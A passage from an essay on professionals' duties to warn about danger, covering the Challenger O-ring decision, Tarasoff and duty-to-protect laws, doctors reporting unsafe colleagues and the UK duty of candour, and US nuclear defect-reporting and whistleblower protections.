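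Nearly all of this history comes from people who campaigned to restore the services. They say that IEEE never published its reasons, so its side is largely missing. IEEE may have wanted to avoid the expense of lawsuits, and to avoid taking sides between managers and the engineers they dismiss, since both are members. IEEE now has an ethics line again, but IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) describes a service for complaints about members, staff and participants in IEEE activities, which is not the kind of help an engineer needs when an employer is ignoring a danger.

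### Why cold weather mattered to Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a steel tube packed with fuel. Thiokol built the boosters in Utah in segments, which workers stacked and joined in Florida. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick and twelve feet across, sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside.

When a booster ignited, the pressure made its steel walls bulge, and the gap that the O-rings had to seal widened by a few hundredths of an inch. The compressed rubber had to spring back within a fraction of a second to fill the wider gap. Cold rubber springs back slowly. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, reported in 1986 that an O-ring at 75°F recovered its shape five times as fast as one at 30°F. The second ring was meant as a backup, but the widening gap could unseat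 it too, and NASA had stopped classing it as a reliable backup in 1982. If gas got past both rings, it could burn through the joint.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at about 53°F, the coldest so far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, inspected the boosters afterwards and found that soot had blown past the first O-ring in two joints. On 31 July he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, that a failure of the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order – loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team to fix it. Thiokol set one up, but that autumn Boisjoly and others on the team complained that they weren't getting the support they needed.

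### The teleconference

The forecast on 27 January 1986 implied that the O-rings would be below 30°F at launch the next morning. That evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA staff at the launch site in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Lund presented that recommendation, so the company was backing its engineers at this stage.

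NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, asked Thiokol, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour.

During the break Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, showing sketches of the joint and photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. They did not poll the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive and that the second O-ring would seal if the first did not. Stanley Reinartz of Marshall asked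 whether anyone disagreed, and nobody in Utah spoke up.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. McDonald kept urging Mulloy and Reinartz to delay the launch, and they said they would pass the concerns on. They spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, later that night and discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

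The Rogers Commission found that Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the official with final authority over the launch, never learned that Thiokol had first recommended against launching or that its engineers still opposed it. The commission thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer", and criticised Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself.

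### Which other authority?

The overruled-judgment rule describes Boisjoly's situation almost word for word, since managers overruled an engineer's judgment when lives were at stake. He had already told his employer, and the client had heard the recommendation and the reasons for it. The rule also required him to tell any other appropriate authority, but it is hard to say who that was.

No outside regulator had to approve a NASA launch. A safety panel advised the agency and Congress but could not stop a launch. With hindsight, the best people for Boisjoly to warn were Aldrich or Moore, who worked for the client, NASA, but ranked above the people who had heard the warning. He had no particular reason to think that Marshall would keep it from them, and he had about twelve hours, most of them overnight, to find out. He could also have tried to warn the astronauts, who had more at stake than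 anyone. NSPE has told engineers to warn tenants and homeowners directly, but an engineer in Utah would have struggled to reach the crew in the hours before launch.

The rule does seem to have required the engineers to answer Reinartz's question. Marshall's managers could reasonably have taken their silence to mean that they had changed their minds. Answering would have been much easier than phoning a stranger at NASA, although it meant contradicting four managers in front of a major customer. It might not have changed anything, given how little McDonald's objections achieved.

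BART's engineers, by contrast, had months to act and state officials who could intervene, but their employer could fire them before they reached the state government.

### Was the evidence good enough?

Some critics argue that Thiokol's managers had a real technical reason to doubt the 53°F limit. The engineers' charts showed soot getting past the O-rings on the coldest flight, at 53°F, but also on one at 75°F, so it was not obvious that temperature mattered. When asked to quantify the risk, Boisjoly said he could not, but that the forecast temperature was "away from goodness in the current data base".

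Edward Tufte, in *Visual Explanations* (1997), blames the way the data were presented. The charts left out the flights without O-ring damage, which are needed to see that damage was more common in the cold. The Rogers Commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used pre-accident records to estimate at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F.

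Boisjoly, Robison, Hoeker and Young replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that on that evening the engineers did not have the O-ring temperatures for all the earlier flights, and that Tufte had mixed up air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. Besides the count of damaged flights, the engineers' case rested on the soot from the 53°F flight, which was blacker and more extensive than the soot from the 75°F one, and on laboratory tests showing that cold O-rings recovered slowly.

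Tufte is right that a better chart might have persuaded people, but the managers' doubts were a poor reason to launch. The data could not show that 53°F was the exact limit of safety, let alone that a launch more than 20 degrees colder was safe. Boisjoly told the Commission that NASA normally expected contractors to prove that a flight was safe, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was not. The overruled-judgment rule does not require such proof. De George's conditions for a duty to go public do require evidence that would convince an impartial observer, so they might well have excused Boisjoly from going to the press.

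### After the accident

Boisjoly gave the Commission his memos and testified about the teleconference. Thiokol then cut him out of much of the work on redesigning the joint, and some colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave with post-traumatic stress in the summer of 1986 and did not return. He sued Thiokol, alleging in part that it had falsely certified the boosters to the government. A federal court in Utah dismissed that claim in 1988 because it considered the launch recommendation an engineering judgment, not a statement of fact that could be false. That same year, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics and died in 2012.

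Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified. After Rogers protested publicly and members of Congress threatened the company's NASA contracts, Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

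## Doctors' duties: warning third parties, reporting colleagues and telling patients

Nearly all practising doctors need a licence, whoever employs them, while many engineers in industry do not. A regulator can therefore end a doctor's career for keeping quiet about a danger, even when the doctor's employer wanted silence. Doctors may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens, report an unsafe colleague, and tell patients when their treatment has gone wrong. American courts created the duty to protect people whom patients threaten. The duty to report colleagues comes mainly from professional codes, and England introduced its legal duty to tell patients after two hospital scandals.

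### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At Moore's request the campus police detained Poddar, then let him go because he seemed rational. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, ordered staff to do nothing more to detain him. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and on 27 October Poddar killed her.

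This is Tatiana's parents' version of events, and Tobriner (1976) started from it in the California Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*. A superior had overruled Moore, much as managers overruled the engineers at Thiokol. The court had to decide whether the therapists owed any duty to Tatiana, who was not their patient.

American common law does not usually require people to prevent someone else's violence, or even to warn the victim, unless they have a special relationship with either person. Tobriner reasoned that therapists have such a relationship with their patients, and pointed out that courts already expected doctors to warn families about a patient's contagious disease. Therapists who determine, or by their profession's standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must therefore use reasonable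 care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step, according to Justia's copy of California's jury instructions, *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist's Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient's Threat*. The court did not hold the campus police to the same duty because they had no such relationship with Poddar or Tatiana.

In its first ruling, in 1974, the court described the duty as one to warn. It then reheard the case and replaced this with the broader duty to protect. Buckner and Firestone (2000) recall in *Where the Public Peril Begins* that many observers considered the first decision an aberration that other states were unlikely to follow.

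The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists could not reliably predict violence and that patients would stop confiding in them. Tobriner replied that therapists only had to use reasonable skill, and that the therapists in this case had allegedly predicted the killing. He accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings, but thought this was reasonable given the lives that other warnings might save. He added that the medical profession's own ethics already let doctors break a confidence to protect an individual or the community. He concluded, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." NSPE's Board of Ethical Review likewise put danger ahead of an engineer's promise to a client.

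Four of the seven justices joined the majority. Justice Clark dissented, joined by one other justice. He argued that the duty would make violence more common, because the patients who most needed help would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts from their therapists. He also argued that therapists would have more people committed to hospital as a precaution. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He did not want courts to punish therapists for failing to predict violence. He also doubted that the parents would win, since the therapists had at least told the police. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided the case.

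### How California narrowed the duty

In 1985 California's legislature moved the law towards Mosk's position. Under the current section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a victim's family cannot sue a psychotherapist for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect people from it, unless the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists are also not liable if they make reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police about the threat, even though this means breaking the patient's confidence.

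A therapist can have a duty to warn even when someone other than the patient reports the threat. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a man told his father that he was thinking of killing his former girlfriend's new boyfriend. The father told the man's therapist, and the man later killed the boyfriend. The trial court considered the therapist immune because the patient had not made the threat to the therapist directly. The appeal court called that reading "unduly narrow" and let the victim's parents continue their lawsuit.

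Lawyers also disagreed about whether a warning was the only way to satisfy the statute. The question matters because a therapist can sometimes protect a victim better by getting the patient into hospital than by phoning the victim, who may not be able to do much about the threat. According to *Back to the Past in California*, the original law let therapists discharge the duty by warning or by other means. In 2012 the legislature removed the references to warning and left a duty to protect. The California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) explains that courts were to keep interpreting the section as they had before.

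Therapists in the state have a separate duty to report such threats to the local police within 24 hours, according to *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence* by CAMFT, the therapists' association. These reports help the state keep guns away from the patient. Therapists must make them even if they have talked the patient out of the threat or arranged treatment.

### "Must warn" and "may warn"

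Other states followed California, though not all made the duty compulsory. In 2012 the economist Griffin Edwards counted 23 states with a statute requiring therapists to warn or protect, and another 10 where court decisions suggested such a duty. Eleven allowed therapists to break a confidence but did not require it. The remaining six had no statute or case law on the subject. *The Tarasoff Rule* lists them as Arkansas, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Mexico and North Dakota. These counts depend on how the researcher reads ambiguous laws, and a 2002 review put only 27 states in the compulsory group.

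A therapist with no statute to follow can be sued by the victim's family for staying silent or by the patient for speaking. One psychiatrist who gave a *Tarasoff* warning was later found liable for breach of confidentiality, according to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*. Such decisions led psychiatrists and other therapists to lobby for statutes specifying what they had to do. The resulting laws still differ on whether the danger must be imminent or merely serious, and on whether the patient must make a specific threat.

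Some evidence suggests that Clark was right about the effects. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that adopted these laws at different times and in different forms, allowing for lasting differences between the states. He estimated that compulsory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. He suggests that some patients avoid treatment that would have kept them from becoming violent.

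That result is striking, but hard to accept from one study. Edwards measured homicides across whole states and did not observe whether any patient avoided therapy. People in therapy probably commit only a small share of homicides, so their behaviour would have to change a lot to raise the total by 5%, and many of them may not know what their state's law requires. In a national survey in the early 1980s, Givelber, Bowers and Blitch found that many therapists outside California believed that *Tarasoff* bound them. If therapists changed their practice regardless of their own state's law, comparing states by the date of their laws is less informative. Still, nobody seems to have produced comparable evidence that the laws save lives.

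### Reporting an unsafe colleague

A therapist with a dangerous patient usually has to act against the patient's wishes, and a doctor who reports a colleague may also have to act against friends, a department and an employer. Opinion 9.4.2 of the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics nevertheless requires doctors to report incompetent or unethical conduct that may put patients at risk. They should first tell the appropriate clinical authorities, such as the hospital's peer review body, in which doctors examine each other's work. They should go directly to the state licensing board if the conduct immediately threatens patients, and to a higher authority if a first report changes nothing.

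These instructions are much clearer than the engineering code's "such other authority as may be appropriate". The association cannot stop anyone from practising, and most American doctors are not members. State licensing boards can stop a doctor from practising, and many states require doctors by law to report dangerous colleagues. A 1986 federal law protects people who give information to peer review bodies from claims for damages, unless they know the information is false. It does not prohibit a hospital from dismissing them for giving that information, whereas the law on nuclear power protects workers in that industry from such dismissal.

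The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom and can have them removed from the medical register, also writes their professional guidance. Its 2012 guidance, *Raising and acting on concerns about patient safety*, requires all doctors to speak up when they believe that a colleague or the way their organisation works is endangering patients. They should normally raise the concern first with a manager or senior colleague. They should contact a regulator if that person is part of the problem, if a local report has not resolved it, or if patients face an immediate and serious risk that the regulator can deal with. Going public is a last resort, and doctors who do so must still protect patients' confidentiality.

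Under the GMC's guidance, doctors do not need proof to raise a concern; an honest and reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. The documented evidence that De George requires would come too late for many patients, because often the only way to establish that a surgeon is unsafe is to count the deaths. The guidance also forbids doctors to sign contracts that would stop them from raising concerns about patient safety, which makes a doctor who signs a gagging clause partly responsible for it.

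### How many doctors report

The best-known figures on whether doctors meet the duty to report colleagues come from *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches and colleagues, 2010). In 2009 the researchers sent a survey to 2,938 American doctors in seven specialties, including surgery, anaesthesia and psychiatry, and 1,891 replied. Only 64% agreed that doctors should report colleagues who are significantly impaired or otherwise incompetent.

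Seventeen percent of the doctors (309) had direct personal knowledge of such a colleague where they worked. About two-thirds of them (204) had reported the colleague to a relevant authority. The most common reason for not reporting, given by 19% of the 309, was a belief that someone else was taking care of the problem. Another 15% thought nothing would come of a report, and 12% feared retribution.

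Fear of punishment was only the third most common reason for not reporting a colleague. A law against retaliation would do little for a doctor who assumes that someone else has already reported the problem, or who expects the hospital to ignore a report. That expectation may be fairly accurate. In 2011 the campaign group Public Citizen examined national records of 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or removed their right to practise there. State licensing boards had taken no action against 55% of them. Some of these doctors may not have deserved further discipline, but a doctor could reasonably conclude that boards often do nothing.

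The true share who stay silent may well be higher than a third, because doctors were describing their own conduct, and those who had ignored a dangerous colleague had reason not to mention it or not to return the survey. An earlier survey, published by Campbell and colleagues in 2007, found that 96% of doctors agreed with the duty to report, yet 45% of those who had encountered an impaired or incompetent colleague had failed to report one at least once. The gap between 96% and 64% is probably due more to how the questions were worded than to a collapse in support.

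Two thirds of doctors who knew of a dangerous colleague said they had acted. Without similar figures for unlicensed engineers, it is impossible to tell how many of those doctors would have acted without licensing, so neither survey shows that licensing fails to encourage reporting.

### Australia's compulsory reports

Australia went further in 2010 by writing the duty into a national law for doctors, nurses and other registered health workers. They must notify the regulator if they reasonably believe that a colleague has practised while intoxicated, committed sexual misconduct at work, or endangered the public through an impairment or a significant departure from professional standards. Employers must report too. An individual who fails to report does not commit a crime but can face professional discipline. The law protects people who report in good faith from legal liability.

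*Mandatory reports of concerns about the health, performance and conduct of health practitioners* (Bismark and colleagues, 2014) analysed 819 of these reports from a 14-month period. About 62% concerned poor professional standards, mostly in clinical care. In 80% of the cases where the researchers knew both people's professions, the person reporting and the person reported shared a profession, so the law did get some colleagues to report each other. But the rate of reports varied about fivefold between the states and territories. It is more likely that many people in the places with low rates stayed silent than that health workers are five times as dangerous in one part of the country as in another, though the researchers could not count the dangers that nobody reported.

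In most of the country, the Australian law also applied to doctors who were treating other doctors. Critics feared that sick doctors would avoid getting help, just as critics of *Tarasoff* had feared that patients would. In a 2013 survey by the mental health charity Beyond Blue, about a third of doctors named the effect on their registration as a barrier to seeking treatment for a mental health problem. Since 2020, most treating practitioners have had to report a patient's impairment only if it creates a substantial risk of harm to the public.

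### How a licence can silence a doctor

Licensing can also make speaking up more dangerous, because an employer that wants to punish a doctor can complain to the regulator. A doctor under investigation may be unable to work anywhere in the profession, while an unlicensed engineer fired for giving a warning can look for work elsewhere. In a 2015 review for the GMC, the former judge Anthony Hooper recommended that employers who refer a doctor should have to disclose whether the doctor had raised concerns about patient safety, and the GMC adopted a version of this.

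As in the American survey, many British health workers still seem to doubt that a report would achieve anything. In the 2023 NHS Staff Survey, completed by more than 700,000 staff of all kinds, about 71% said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only about 57% were confident that their organisation would address the concern.

### Bristol and Mid Staffordshire

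Stephen Bolsin became an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988 and noticed that heart operations on babies took longer there than he was used to, and that too many of the babies died. In 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance. He spent several years collecting data on the deaths and sharing it with colleagues. In January 1995 the heart team met to decide whether to operate on Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old. Bolsin was opposed, but the others decided to go ahead, and Joshua died on the operating table the next day.

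A public inquiry led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. Many people in the hospital and some in government had known of concerns about the unit. Bolsin moved to Australia and later said he could not have continued his career in Britain.

In 1998 the GMC had already struck off one surgeon, James Wisheart, and banned another, Janardan Dhasmana, from operating on children for three years. It also struck off Roylance, who had not operated on anyone but was a doctor as well as chief executive. The GMC held that he should have acted on the warnings he received. He appealed to the Privy Council, then the highest court for such cases, and lost. No engineering body could have struck off the Thiokol managers unless they held licences.

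Kennedy recommended that everyone working in the National Health Service should have a duty of candour, an obligation to tell patients when something has gone wrong. The government did not make it law. Between 2005 and 2009, staff at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, left some patients without food, water or clean bedding. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, filed about a hundred reports of poor care and falsified waiting times. Colleagues threatened her, and managers did little.

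The hospital also hid its mistakes from families. John Moore-Robinson, aged 20, died in 2006 after the emergency department sent him home with a ruptured spleen. A consultant wrote an internal report that criticised his care, and the trust withheld it from his parents and the coroner. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, recommended in 2013 that organisations and individual professionals should have a legal duty of candour, with criminal penalties for deliberately obstructing it.

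### A duty with small fines

The government put the legal duty of candour on organisations only and left professional regulators to oversee individual doctors and nurses. The duty has applied to National Health Service bodies in England since November 2014 and to other registered care providers since April 2015. It is triggered when an unintended or unexpected incident causes death or significant harm, and in some cases when the incident could have done so. The organisation must tell the patient or family in person as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of what it knows, apologise, explain what it will investigate and follow up in writing.

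The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, enforces the duty but has seldom punished breaches. In 2019 it fined Bradford's hospital trust £1,250 for taking too long to tell a baby's family about failings in the baby's care and to apologise. It brought its first prosecution in 2020, nearly six years after the duty took effect. University Hospitals Plymouth had not been open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy, and a court ordered it to pay about £12,500, most of it in legal costs. Both sums are tiny for organisations that spend hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

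A lack of penalties could mean that hospitals usually comply, or that breaches go undetected. As with engineers who fail to warn, the regulator may never learn about a breach unless someone at the hospital reveals it. Parliament's human rights committee concluded in May 2024 that it was "far from clear" whether the health service was meeting its duties of candour, the law firm CMS reports in *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill and its implications for public sector transparency*.

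### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

A bill now before Parliament, known as the Hillsborough Law, would extend legal duties of candour to individuals. It is named after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 football supporters died and the police blamed the crowd to hide their own mistakes. According to Capsticks' *hillsborough law bill the headlines*, the bill covers health service organisations and many of the people who work for them, and would for the first time back an individual's statutory duty of candour with criminal sanctions.

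The duty has two stages, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Officials must come forward if they think their acts or information may be relevant to a public inquiry, an inquest or another investigation the bill covers. They must then give whatever help the investigators direct, without favouring their own position. Public bodies would also have to adopt codes of ethics that include candour, and officials who seriously mislead the public could face prosecution. Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* reports that the government plans to extend the duty to investigations of serious healthcare incidents, including major maternity reviews.

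The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a dispute over whether it should cover the intelligence services. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reports that the government agreed to include them, with a secure process for disclosing sensitive information. She expected the House of Lords to approve the bill within weeks, but it was still in the Lords in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*. The Lords had amended it in committee by then. A campaign group wants the offence of misleading the public to cover members of both houses and expects a vote on 7 December, according to ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*.

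The bill would have made it harder for the Mid Staffordshire trust to withhold the consultant's report from the coroner. Its duty of candour depends on an investigation, though, so it might have done less for Bolsin, who needed people to act while the babies were still alive. A separate part of the bill would make it an offence for holders of public office to breach a duty to prevent death or serious injury, and the offence could apply before an inquiry opens.

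## Nuclear power: a legal duty to report joined to legal protection

American nuclear law settles most of the questions that engineering codes leave vague. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other civilian uses of radioactive material. Section 206 of the Act requires senior people in the industry to report serious defects to the NRC, and section 211 forbids employers to punish workers who raise safety concerns. The two sections mostly cover different people, so an engineer several levels below a director has a right to warn but not the director's duty to do so.

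### Directors and officers must report

Section 206, in the U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), applies to individual directors and "responsible officers" of firms that build, own, operate or supply parts for a facility regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They must notify the NRC immediately if they have information reasonably indicating either a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" or a breach of a rule relating to such hazards.

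The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, known as Part 21. It defines a responsible officer as a president, vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the regulated work. A substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that causes "a major reduction in the degree of protection provided to public health and safety". At a power plant, the rules mainly cover parts that keep coolant in the reactor, shut it down safely or limit the radiation that escapes in an accident.

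Suppose the weld engineer's employer makes reactor coolant pipes and has delivered one with the bad weld. The company has 60 days to work out whether the weld could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report. If it finds a hazard, it must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person then has two days to notify the NRC by fax or phone, and 30 days to send a written report. This process can lawfully take more than two months, although the Act uses the word "immediately". The 60 days start only when someone finishes the document that first identifies the problem, so a company that documents the problem slowly gets more time.

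The engineer has no personal duty under Part 21 to call the NRC, but the rules permit anyone in that position to do so. The NRC accepts collect calls and will withhold callers' names as far as the law allows.

Directors and officers may stay silent only if they actually know that someone has already notified the NRC in writing. They can't assume that someone else is dealing with the problem, as some doctors did about dangerous colleagues.

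A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC personally faces a civil fine. The Atomic Energy Act set the maximum at $100,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $300,000. By comparison, the maximum fine for a licensed engineer in Illinois is $10,000. Wilfully breaking Part 21's reporting rules is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison.

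Executives could try to avoid the duty by making sure nobody tells them about defects. To prevent this, Part 21 requires companies to have procedures for passing the information up and to let the NRC inspect their records.

### Workers may report

Section 211 of the U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act* protects employees of nuclear licensees, their contractors and subcontractors, and the NRC. Their employer may not fire or otherwise penalise them for reporting an alleged violation of nuclear law to the employer, refusing to take part in one after pointing it out, testifying, or helping to enforce the law. They don't have to exhaust internal channels first, whereas De George would require that before they went public. The section does not protect employees who deliberately cause a violation without being told to.

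The section protects reports of alleged violations but does not mention danger. A worker who reports a risky but legal practice may therefore have a weaker claim. This matters less in nuclear power than it would in most industries, because NRC rules and licence conditions cover so much of what a plant does.

An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The department is supposed to investigate within 30 days and issue an order within 90. If it has not made a final decision after a year, the employee can take the case to a federal court, which considers it from the beginning.

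The employee only has to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer then wins only if it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Congress changed the burden of proof in 1992, when it also renumbered the section from 210 to 211, according to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*. Under this test, the three BART engineers would have had to show that going to a board member contributed to their dismissal. BART would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway, perhaps for lying to their managers.

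If the employee wins, the department must order the employer to reinstate them with back pay, and can award further compensation. If the employee asks, it must also make the employer pay the employee's reasonable legal costs.

The NRC has its own ban on retaliation, which for reactors is 10 CFR 50.7, *Employee protection* (2011). The NRC can penalise the employer but cannot reinstate the worker. A worker may therefore need to complain to the Department of Labor to get compensation and to the NRC to change how the plant is run.

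The same rule, in a later copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection*, bars employment agreements and settlements from including terms that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from taking information to the NRC. A confidentiality agreement therefore cannot lawfully stop the weld engineer from sending the test results to the regulator. The General Medical Council tells doctors not to sign agreements that restrict reporting, while the nuclear rule restricts the agreements themselves. The nuclear rule does not clearly protect an employee who wants to speak to a newspaper.

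Section 211 also separates the alleged hazard from the worker's retaliation complaint. The NRC may not delay action on an alleged substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. If the Department of Labor decides that no retaliation took place, the NRC may not treat that finding as evidence that the hazard isn't real.

### What the NRC does with a report

The NRC's allegation programme handles claims of problems at regulated facilities. The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 the year before, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. One allegation can contain several concerns. Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about users of nuclear materials, such as hospitals and fuel factories. A worker who contacts the NRC therefore has a reasonable chance of having the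 problem confirmed.

The NRC also uses the number of allegations to find plants where people are afraid to speak up. It compares each site with the median, which was three allegations from onsite sources in 2024, and looks more closely at sites far above it. Allegations at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in its operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a "chilled work environment", in which most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their managers.

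Yet the NRC did not substantiate any of the individual retaliation complaints from Saint Lucie that year. It could establish that many people were afraid without establishing that a manager had punished any one of them. The monitoring is useful because inspectors can act on a pattern even when no individual worker could win a case. But a high number of allegations may mean that workers distrust their managers, that they trust the regulator enough to call it, or both. A plant with no allegations might be safe, or its workers might be too afraid to report problems.

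### When the regulator's own staff disagree

The NRC has procedures for disagreement among its own staff. Employees who object to a document they are working on can refuse to concur and attach their reasons, which managers must consider before approving the document. Employees who disagree with an established position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. A rule requiring managers to consider written objections before giving approval might have helped before the Challenger launch, when the engineers' objections never reached the NASA officials with final authority.

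These procedures guarantee an answer, but the agency is judging its own position. Michael Peck, an NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the second procedure to challenge the NRC's handling of earthquake risks there. The agency rejected his argument in 2014. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Safety Improving, but NRC Withholding Safety Data and Punishing Whistleblowers* alleges that the NRC moved Peck into a dead-end job and did the same to Lawrence Criscione, who had warned about flood protection at a plant in South Carolina. It argues that other staff who see such treatment learn to keep quiet.

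Federal agencies must report to Congress each year how many of their supervisors failed to meet standards for protecting whistleblowers, as the NRC (2026) explained in a June letter to a Senate committee. But it is hard to prove that a dead-end job was retaliation, so the count could easily miss such cases.

### Millstone: the regulator already knew

George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. During refuelling, workers move hot used fuel into a deep pool of water. In 1992 Galatis realised workers at the oldest reactor were routinely moving the entire core into its pool, although the safety analysis behind the licence assumed they would normally move about a third. They had also moved fuel sooner after shutdown than the licence allowed. If the cooling system had failed with that much hot fuel in the pool, the water could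 have boiled.

Galatis argued with the company for about two years, then went to the NRC in 1994. NRC staff had known about the practice for years and had not stopped it. In August 1995 Galatis and a campaign group petitioned the NRC to suspend the reactor's licence. The reactor shut down for refuelling that November and never restarted. *Time* magazine put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month the other two reactors had also shut down.

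The NRC then kept one of the two newer reactors closed until 1998 and the other until 1999, and made the company hire outsiders to oversee how it handled workers' concerns. In 1997 it fined the company $2.1 million, its largest fine up to that time. Two years later the company agreed to pay $10 million and pleaded guilty to federal crimes that included giving the NRC false information about operator training.

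Sections 206 and 211 were both in force by the time Galatis spoke up, and he knew exactly where to report, but this helped little while the regulator tolerated the practice. He also described being harassed and shunned, and he left the industry. Legal remedies such as reinstatement can't stop colleagues from shunning someone who reports a problem.

Galatis had found that Millstone was using methods its licence did not cover. Licensing is meant to make a company show that its methods are safe before using them. This mattered even though some NRC staff had regarded the practice as safe, other plants also moved whole cores into their pools, and Millstone's pool never boiled.

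### Davis-Besse: punishment for a false answer

In August 2001 the NRC warned American nuclear plants that cracks might be forming in the metal nozzles that pass through their reactor lids. It asked the plants most at risk to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. In letters that autumn, it overstated how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years, when boric acid deposits from leaking coolant had hidden parts of it.

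NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep through the steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure coolant. The plant stayed shut for two years.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. The company later paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Separate juries convicted two employees of concealing information from the NRC and making false statements to it: David Geisen, an engineering manager, in 2007, and Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's coolant system, in 2008. Both received probation and small fines. Siemaszko's supporters argued that he had tried to get the lid cleaned in 2000, that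 managers had cut the work short, and that the company had made him a scapegoat.

Prosecutors relied on a general law against lying to the federal government. Section 206 would not have applied to Siemaszko because he was neither a director nor a responsible officer. If he had known about the deposits and said nothing to anyone, prosecuting him would have been much harder. His crime was helping to give a false answer after the regulator had asked. In that respect, the case is closer to the duty of candour in Britain's Hillsborough bill, which begins with an investigation, than to an engineer's duty to come forward.

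The prosecutions also fit awkwardly with a law that puts its duty to report on directors and officers. Prosecutors charged two employees and a contractor, but none of the company's senior executives, and a jury acquitted the contractor. Executives make the decisions about schedules and money that lead to such failures, but most of the evidence comes from engineers, who write and check the technical letters.

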